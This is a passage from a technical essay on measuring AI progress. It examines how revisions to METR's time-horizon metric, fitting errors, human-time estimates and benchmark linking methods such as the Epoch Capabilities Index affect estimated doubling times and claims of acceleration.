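METR describes progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid" under the new version. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher, because the same number of days contains 1.26 times as many doublings. The horizon grows by a factor of 6.9 per year instead of 4.6.

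The new doubling time lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval reflects how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two versions share many tasks, a difference of this size is harder to attribute to chance than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

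METR's two estimates also use different sets of models, which could have caused some of the change. To check, we can fit a line to only the seven models that have both old and new values in METR's table of changes. The doubling time is 174 days with the old values and 138 days with the new ones, so the growth rate is again 26% higher. The choice of models is therefore not the main cause.

Most of the change comes from a wider gap between the 2023 and 2025 models. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of all five 2025 models rose by 7% to 55%. Among those five, the doubling time is 122 days with the old values and 118 with the new. Five models released within nine months cannot give a precise growth rate, but they show no sign of the large change in the longer trend. The new version mostly stretched the scale between a few minutes and an hour, which is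 consistent with Costa's estimate of a factor of about 1.2.

The revision hardly moved the figure for the whole period since 2019, but it made the rise from the oldest models to GPT-4 smaller and the rise from GPT-4 to the newest models larger. These changes nearly cancelled, so the total rise from the oldest model to Claude Opus 4.5 changed by only 11%, or 0.15 doublings. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 under version 1.1, so it combined their old values with the new values for later models. It found that the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old series. If METR had run the three oldest models on the new tasks, their horizons might have fallen as GPT-4's did, and the extra bend might have disappeared.

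### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 (the March 2023 release) and GPT-5 (August 2025) each have a value under both versions of METR's time horizon. We therefore have all four combinations of model and version, whereas leaderboards usually give only two.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Gain | 4.7 doublings | 5.9 doublings |

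The gain in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons. Under version 1.0, GPT-5's horizon is 25.6 times GPT-4's, a gain of 4.7 doublings. If an analyst instead compares the version 1.0 value for GPT-4 with the revised value for GPT-5, the horizon rises from 5.4 to 214 minutes, a gain of 5.3 doublings.

The real gain is 5.9 doublings measured under version 1.1 and 4.7 measured under version 1.0. The changed conventions account for −0.6 doublings in the first case and +0.6 in the second, so even the sign of their contribution depends on which version we use. Averaging the two results gives a real gain of 5.3 doublings and a contribution of zero from the conventions. This average hides the effect of the revision, which raised the measured gain by about 1.3 doublings, or more than a quarter.

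The cancellation is a coincidence. GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which are changes of almost the same size in doublings. If we used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead, whose time horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, the conventions would account for either +0.6 or −1.2 doublings.

OpenAI released the two models in the table 877 days apart. That gives a doubling time of 188 days under version 1.0, 148 days under version 1.1, and 165 days for the joined series, which doesn't measure the trend on either suite. The version 1.1 figure is probably the best of the three, because METR had removed faulty tasks and added long ones.

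These numbers are less precise than they look. GPT-5's confidence interval under version 1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about two doublings. GPT-4's values also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take on a task is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI.

The comparison under version 1.1 is also flawed because the two models ran in different harnesses. METR mentions in a footnote that it ran this GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old harness, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model. GPT-5 ran in the new harness. The effect is probably small. On the new tasks, the slightly newer GPT-4o had a horizon of 6 minutes in the old harness and 5 in the new one. If GPT-4's horizon had fallen by the same fraction, the gain to GPT-5 would be 6.2 doublings instead of 5.9.

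### Separating the tasks from the harness

METR ran three models on both suites in both harnesses. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The time horizon grows by 3.4 doublings from GPT-4o to o3 on the old tasks in the old harness, and by 4.6 on the new tasks in the new harness. Changing only the tasks adds 0.9 doublings in either harness, while changing only the harness adds 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the tasks. About three-quarters of the difference comes from the tasks. This supports METR's view that the harness had a relatively small effect, though rounding GPT-4o's horizon to 5 minutes could alone change the gain by more than 0.1 doublings.

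The harness affected models differently. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria than in Inspect, which suggests that something in Vivaria suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell slightly, from 289 to 270. METR checked whether the new harness made particular tasks easier or harder and found no systematic pattern. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference.

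Whether the new harness, Inspect, makes progress look faster than Vivaria did depends mainly on whether the comparison includes GPT-4o. On the old tasks, the time horizon doubles 5.0 times from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it doubles 2.4 times in Vivaria and 2.2 times in Inspect. These are too few models to determine whether newer harnesses favour newer models on the longest tasks, and Meng and colleagues could not determine this from METR's data either.

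### A fitting error that tilted the trend

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that affected both versions. The program was supposed to choose the curve that best fitted the results, but it also included a penalty on β² that favoured smaller slopes, a common statistical technique called *regularisation*. METR found that this made every curve slightly too flat.

A flatter curve raises the horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 50% at 8 hours if the slope is 1, but at 11.3 hours if the slope is 0.8, because it falls more slowly as tasks get longer. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of 16-minute tasks, the 50% point is at shorter tasks, so the same flattening lowers it from 4 minutes to 2.8.

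In this invented example, the true rise from 4 minutes to 8 hours is a factor of 120. The flatter curves give a factor of 240, which adds one doubling of false progress. Correcting the real error had a smaller effect, reducing recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings, and changing earlier models' horizons by less. Horizons doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The error therefore overstated the growth rate over that period by less than 10%. METR could refit the curves to its existing results without rerunning any models.

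The calculation is still sensitive to the shape of the curve. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but real models sometimes do. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve and raise the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better.

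METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curves. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Giving every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. METR's figures imply that with a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

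### How much a few tasks can matter

About 15% of the version 1.1 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. To see whether this had distorted the results, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop came from five public machine-learning research problems that METR took from a set called RE-Bench. On one, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

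Contamination would explain this pattern, but so would a real improvement in the skills these tasks require. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did unusually well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimising a program. METR therefore considers the scores legitimate. Even so, a handful of tasks moved the horizon by 0.7 doublings, and an equally valid suite with fewer optimisation problems would have given a much lower result.

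The published confidence interval already allows for this sort of variation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the version 1.1 rate. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy this result is. It is noisy mainly because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so few of them could show the limit of its ability.

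### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on how accurately METR knows the time each task takes a person. Usually about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had too few usable timings for 29% of the version 1.1 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, where the newest models' time horizons fall. METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

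METR calculates that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Single timings are somewhat more accurate. METR's figures imply that 80% of averages of four successful attempts are within a factor of about 1.7.

Random errors of this kind can still bias the result. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A model that completes a "16-hour" task may have done work that takes a person ten hours. Weak models fail these tasks either way, so the error mainly raises the horizons of the strongest models and makes the trend steeper.

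METR estimated the size of this bias by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times with no error. This suggests a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, a reduction of 36%. With only the private tasks, it would be 5 hours and 20 minutes. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. METR warns against relying on these numbers because it had no error-free data to check the extrapolation against, and the true reduction for the leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

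A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed much more.

One test shifted all the human times in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it cannot change the doubling time.

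Another test included people's failed attempts at tasks. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer, so leaving out the attempt makes the task seem shorter than it is. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest model had gained 28% and the newest 47%, the total rise would have grown by only 0.2 doublings.

ErnestScribbler's results are compatible with METR's finding that errors in the human times exaggerate the newest horizons. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes 0.64 doublings, about 9% of the 7.5 doublings since GPT-4, so the long trend hardly changes. But Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two and a half months later, a gain of 1.3 doublings. If the correction applied only to Opus 4.6, it would remove half of that gain. The long-run doubling time is therefore much more reliable than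 any conclusion from the last few points on the chart.

METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time by more. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. If it happened, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. Suppose a task recorded as eight hours would take the people who did the short tasks 16 hours. The horizons of the strongest models would then be half what they should be, while those of weak models would be correct, so progress would have been faster than the chart shows. This would partly offset the bias that METR found.

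The reanalysis kept METR's tasks and changed only the human times. Replacing version 1.0 with version 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%, more than twice the effect of any change ErnestScribbler tried. METR also considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

Version 1.1 was also short-lived. None of its tasks took people more than 30 hours, and METR stopped adding models to the chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next revision, TH2. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

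Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued well beyond the range that version 1.1 could measure.

The new doubling time of about 110 days lies between the version 1.1 figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Comparing it with either figure does not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, because the tasks and the range of dates have changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) incorrectly gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to the version 1.1 figure since 2023. The original plot, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about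 seven months.

A time horizon puts old and new tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a person. The formula treats two four-hour tasks the same way, whichever suite they come from. METR can therefore add longer tasks without starting a new scale, but the scale is only as reliable as the human times. Faisal reports that most of these times in TH2 are estimates.

Errors that vary randomly from task to task would partly cancel out, but a shared tendency to overestimate the length of long tasks would not. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If the estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true length, and only the models at the end of that year could do such tasks, one of those doublings would be false and the true doubling time would be 5.1 months. The same error would matter much less over several years. Paying people to complete even a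 small random sample of the longest tasks would be expensive, but it would show whether the estimates have this bias.

METR also gave models tasks that require judgment and have no answer a program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

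Models showed signs of improvement at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. These ratings cannot be converted into a doubling time because nobody knows how large the gap between them is. METR also had too few of these tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

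OpenAI reported a similar gap that same week, with its models doing worse on tasks its employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam estimated 80% horizons on real work from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal reports that Naam got about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI, and that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. As with METR's visual computer tasks, constant ratios would mean that horizons on real work and on METR's original tasks have the same doubling time. If the ratios are growing, progress on real work is slower, and METR's doubling time describes only the kind of task that a program can grade.

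## Joining old and new measurements on one scale

Most benchmarks have no common unit like METR's human time, so nobody can compare 60% on an old test with 45% on a new one without knowing how the two scales relate. Exam boards face the same problem whenever they replace a question paper. They solve it by *linking*, which uses questions or test-takers that the two tests share, called *anchors*, to put both sets of scores on one scale.

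### The straight-line conversion

The Duolingo English Test, a language exam, adds new questions all the time, so its developers keep re-estimating how hard the questions are. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, explain that the results from each period determine the ability scale only up to a straight-line conversion:

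ability on the old scale = A × ability on the new scale + B

A is the stretch and B is the offset. Both are needed because an item response model has no natural zero or unit. A common choice is to put zero at the group's average ability and use the spread of its abilities as the unit. The zero then moves if the next group is stronger, and the unit changes if that group is more varied.

We can find A and B from the questions that appear in both periods, because a question should be equally hard each time. In this invented example, five questions appear in both exams.

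| Shared question | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The old difficulties are twice as spread out as the new ones, so A is 2. The average difficulty is 0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one, so B is 0 − 2 × (−0.5), or 1. Someone with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale therefore has 2 × 1.2 + 1, or 3.4, on the old one. This is the mean–sigma method, which matches the averages and standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties. Jewsbury and colleagues use it as a first step, then match the whole curve of expected scores for each question.

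### Anchors that have changed

Suppose question 5 leaks before the second exam, and its difficulty on the new scale falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The same calculation now gives A = 2.77 and B = 1.94. This one leaked question moves the person with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale from 3.4 to 5.3 on the old scale.

Question 5 is easy to identify as the faulty anchor here. The new line predicts an old difficulty of about 0.6 for it, but its old difficulty was 2. No other question is off by as much as 1. Repeating the calculation with the other four questions gives the correct values again, 2 and 1.

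Jewsbury and colleagues automate this with a program that fits a line, drops the 10% of anchors farthest from it and refits the line, up to five times. They tested the whole procedure on four quarterly periods, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The linked difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data.

This check finds only anchors that have changed differently from the rest. If all five questions leak and each becomes 0.5 easier on the new scale, they still fall exactly on a line. A stays at 2 but B rises to 2, so everyone who takes the new exam seems one unit more able than they are. AI testers have more reason to worry about this than exam boards do, because developers can train a model on every old question at once.

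### Why frozen models make good anchors

Test-takers can serve as anchors too. If the same group takes both tests, a line fitted to their pairs of scores converts one scale to the other. This is awkward with people, who may learn something between the tests. A frozen model doesn't change, so a tester can run it on the second test years later, as often as necessary.

However, a frozen model may have memorised some of the old questions. Suppose familiarity raised every anchor's old score by 5 points. The link will then make the new test look 5 points harder than it is, and converting a new model's score to the old scale will inflate it by 5 points. The old models' scores are inflated by the same amount, so the measured growth is still correct. If familiarity helped some anchors more than others, the measured growth will be wrong.

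When companies retire old models, testers lose anchors that they cannot replace. The precision of the slope depends on how many anchors there are and how far apart their scores lie:

standard error of the slope ≈ noise / (spread of the anchors × √number of anchors)

If the weakest models disappear first, the remaining anchors bunch together near the top. Halving their spread doubles the standard error of the slope, and making up for that takes four times as many anchors. Testers can instead join the oldest test to the newest through one in between, but the combined slope then carries the error from both links. If each link's slope has an independent standard error of 10%, the combined slope has an error of about 14%.

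Judge models can also become unavailable. Artificial Analysis replaced a judge model twice in the first half of 2026 because the previous one had been deprecated, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A tester can no longer use the old judge to mark new answers after such a change, but can still have the new judge mark earlier answers if anyone kept them.

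Open-weight models avoid this problem, because a company cannot withdraw a model that testers have already downloaded. Artificial Analysis used an open-weight model to play the customer in a test of simulated customer service, partly so that the same version would stay available. Costa says that a sound record of progress requires, among other things, a panel of open-weight models that testers rerun repeatedly. Such a panel would fill a large gap, since none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's record had a METR time horizon.

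### An audit of two real links

Costa used public data up to 12 August 2026 to test how well a handful of shared models can join two measurements. One link connects the two versions of METR's time horizon:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, the two versions would differ only by a constant. The seven models with values on both versions gave a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so the new version stretches the old scale. Leaving out each model in turn gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single model is responsible for the stretch.

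The size of the stretch is much less certain than its direction. A doubling time of six months under the old version could become anywhere from 4.3 to 5.9 months under the new one. Costa's calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, but errors in them tend to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope may be steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models, and a link based on all of them might be more precise.

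Even a perfect link would not show which version is better. Converting the old horizons to the new scale makes past growth look faster, and converting the new ones to the old scale makes recent growth look slower.

The other link joins MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. Costa repeated the calculation on four scales.

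| Scale on which the line is fitted | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar conversion based on the bell curve | 1.043 |
| Percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

The same twelve scores therefore suggest an offset on the first two scales and a stretch on the other two. The percentage scale alone can make an offset look like a stretch. If a harder test lowers every score by 1 logit, models that scored 70% and 90% will score 46% and 77%, and the gap between them will grow from 20 points to 31.

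Logits suit scores that cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but Costa points out that this does not make them the only correct choice. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the conversion could substantially compress or stretch the scale. MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning and offers more answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability. In that case, no conversion will hold for every model.

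Both links have too few anchors to detect a moderate stretch. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 anchors for the METR link and about 23 for the MMLU link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Anchors with a wider spread of scores would reduce these numbers. If the spread were 50% larger, about 15 would be enough for the METR link. Maintainers planning a new version should therefore run models from across the range of old scores, and from several companies, before any of those models become unavailable.

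METR also has a second kind of anchor, the 102 tasks whose text stayed the same. These could make the link between the old and new measurements more precise, although the change of harness may have made the tasks easier or harder.

### Many benchmarks at once

Each of Costa's links joins two tests. Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks in a single calculation, which became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have taken all the benchmarks, but many have taken several, and these models connect the tests to one another. The formula is

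score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When α is 1, the equation is the one-parameter formula from educational testing. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% when α is 1 and 95% when α is 3.

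The formula treats a whole benchmark as one question. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models would do little to connect the tests. A program then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced the scores.

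Many sets of values reproduce the scores equally well. A model with a capability of 2 has an expected score of σ(1), or 73%, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and an α of 1. Adding 100 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the gap, and so the score, unchanged. Multiplying both by 10 makes the gap ten times as large, but dividing α by 10 cancels this, and the score is again 73%. Scores alone therefore cannot determine the zero point or the unit, which are the unknowns B and A in the exam example.

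Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. This rules out adding a constant to every difficulty, which would move WinoGrande's away from 0, and rescaling, which would change its α. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

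### How ECI sets its scale

ECI fixes two models instead of one benchmark. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines both the zero point and the unit:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

As a rough illustration, Ho and colleagues estimate the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 on their scale. One unit on that scale would then equal about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 would have an ECI of about 125.

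The index has grown since the paper and now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses each model's best result on each benchmark, so a model's overall score can combine results from different settings. For example, the mathematics result could come from a run at maximum effort and the coding result from a run at medium effort.

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new data arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. Suppose new results widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%. Those two models stay at 130 and 150 by definition, so a stronger model at 160 drops to about 157 if its estimated distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet has not changed. The whole curve becomes about 9% less steep, but the ratio between growth in one period and another stays the same. Epoch AI therefore calls absolute slopes on the index meaningless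 and treats only changes in slope as informative. It also says it may revise the values of 130 and 150 as new models and benchmarks arrive.

Refitting lets later evidence correct earlier mistakes. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. As more models succeed, the estimates should improve, and the latest models' scores may change as a result. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date they looked it up.

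The uncertainty is already large for individual models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so this interval spans more than one doubling.

ECI treats the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. If a model has been tested on both, the fit uses only its score on the corrected version. This avoids counting closely related results twice, but it discards the direct comparison between the versions, so the fit has to connect them through models' results on other tests.

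### Can such a scale absorb a trend?

When astronomers used the Moon's position to determine Ephemeris Time, an error in the Moon's predicted acceleration became an unnoticed error in the time scale. A capability scale could absorb errors in a similar way if old and new models never took the same tests.

Suppose every 2025 model takes only test X, every 2026 model takes only test Y, and all of them score 50%. Each model's capability then equals the difficulty of its test. These scores are consistent with equally hard tests and no improvement, but also with a much harder test Y and rapid progress. Suppose one of the 2025 models also takes test Y and scores 27%. If α is 1 for both tests, that model is one unit below Y's difficulty, so the 2026 models are one unit better. Estimating α as well would require several models that took both tests.

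Ho and colleagues had many shared models. They also gave their program no release dates, so the roughly straight rise in capability that they found was not built in as an assumption. In this respect their scale is safer than Ephemeris Time, which relied on tables that already contained a value for the Moon's acceleration. Real progress cannot disappear from the scale as long as enough old and new models share tests.

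The joined scale can still show false progress. Many of the scores come from outside sources, which do not always run different models in the same harness. The formula has no term for the harness, so it counts any extra points from a better harness as model capability. Joining 38 benchmarks does not remove this error if harnesses improved on many of them at the same time. The earlier comparison of publicised benchmarks with others tests for a related problem, but it cannot detect an error that affects both groups equally.

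The shape of the curve is another assumption. Ho and colleagues tried replacing σ with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. With σ, a rise from 90% to 95% requires almost four times as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 55%, while with the straight line both require the same amount. The choice of curve can therefore affect whether progress seems to speed up if the newest models have mostly high scores. Results on harder benchmarks, where those models score nearer 50%, limit this effect.

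A joined scale can be checked against a measurement that was not used to build it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates, calculated without METR's time horizons, predicted the logarithm of those horizons well (R² = 0.85). Epoch AI has since added the time horizons to ECI as one of its 59 benchmarks. Their influence is probably small, but agreement between ECI and METR's chart is no longer fully independent evidence.

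### One number and many skills

A single capability score does not show differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks a model to identify where a picture was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The newsletter Interconnects similarly objects that averages can hide a very different result on one test.

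Changing the mix of skills that an index measures can also distort its trend. Suppose models gain 1 unit a year in programming and 0.2 units in law. An index that gives both skills equal weight rises by 0.6 units a year. If the maintainers keep adding programming tests until the index contains almost nothing else, its growth approaches 1 unit a year. Progress seems to accelerate, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

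Ho and colleagues accept that capability has more than one dimension, but they defend the single score because it predicts most results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. One number would be unlikely to predict so many different tests this well if the skills they measure had little in common. The score is therefore a reasonable summary of broad progress, but a poor guide to any one skill.

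A fuller reply is to give each model several abilities. With four, the formula becomes

logit p = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the model's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ describe how much each ability matters on a particular benchmark, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. In a four-axis version of ECI, the abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. This version can represent a model that is strong at science and weak at puzzles, which the single score cannot do.

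The extra freedom makes the scale harder to determine. That version had results for only about 6% of the possible pairs of model and test, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. This is usually true, but it brings back the risk of circularity, because the assumption now accounts for some of the apparent progress of models with few test results. The risk is greatest on the axis for older tests, which nobody had run on the newest models. Collecting more test results would help more than making the formula more elaborate.

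Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. All these indices have the same general level as ECI, so they can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models as a group have improved more in mathematics than in programming.

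### When an index changes its tests

A weighted average doesn't adjust for difficulty, so replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50. A chart that joined the two versions would show the change in tests as a sudden loss of almost a third of AI ability.

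A change of tests affects models differently, so adding 23 points to every new score would not repair the chart. In June 2026, version 4.1 upgraded three tests, dropped one and changed the weights. Five models have scores from both before and after the change, in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and in its announcement of the new version (2026).

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
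|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Under the new version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 6 points to 12, and DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook Kimi K2.6, although none of the models had changed. The new version gave more weight to agentic tasks, so these shifts may reflect real differences in skill that counted for less in the old version.

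These five models also show that a link can be unreliable when it rests on a few anchors with similar scores. A least-squares line through all five has a slope of 1.48, which suggests that the new version greatly widens the gaps between models. Without GPT-5.5, the slope is 0.49, which suggests that the new version narrows those gaps, so neither line can be used to convert old scores.

When only the grading of a test changes, Artificial Analysis can regrade old answers. In September 2026 it raised the time limit for checking programs on one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds, so that slow but correct programs would pass, and regraded the results. In November it regraded all models on a physics test after the test's creators made the grading more reliable.

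Ratings based on comparisons between models need different treatment, because a new competitor can change everyone's rating. One part of the index, AA-Briefcase, compares models' work on realistic business projects. Its rating scale sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000, and each model's contribution to the index is frozen when the model is added. The test score is (rating − 500) / 2,000, limited to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort therefore scores 25%, and a gain of 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points to the test score. Because AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, that gain adds 0.75 index points. Freezing keeps later competitors from changing old scores, but if the judges change, models added at different times may have been judged by different standards.

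Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses an item response model to compare AI models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the index for its charts of progress over time. Adding a hard test doesn't have to lower scores on this scale, because the calculation can attribute the low results to the test's difficulty. It can do this accurately only if enough older models, or models of known ability, have been run on the new test.

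## Testing claims that AI progress has sped up

A rising curve can be good evidence that models are improving, even on a distorted scale. It is much weaker evidence that they are improving faster than before, because a change in the scale can steepen the curve even when progress is steady. In this invented example, a company releases a model every six months, each better than the last by the same amount, and testers adopt new conventions with model 4.

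| Model | Old conventions throughout | Offset from model 4 | Stretch from model 4 | Same stretch for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 101 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 4 | 115 | 120 | 119 | 119 |
| 5 | 120 | 125 | 128 | 128 |
| 6 | 125 | 130 | 137 | 137 |

The offset causes one jump, after which scores rise by 10 points a year as before. The stretch makes later gains 1.8 times as large, so growth seems to rise from 10 points a year to 18. Nobody could tell these published scores from those produced by a real acceleration. But if the testers rerun models 1 and 2 under the new conventions, they get 92 and 101, and the apparent acceleration disappears.

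Noise also makes an estimate of acceleration less precise than an estimate of growth. If models come out at regular intervals and their scores are equally noisy, the change in slope between the two halves of the record has four times the standard error of the overall slope. An analyst would need 16 times as many models to estimate the change as precisely as the overall slope. If the suspected change comes three-quarters of the way through the record, its standard error is at least six times that of the overall slope.

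### The speed-up of 2024

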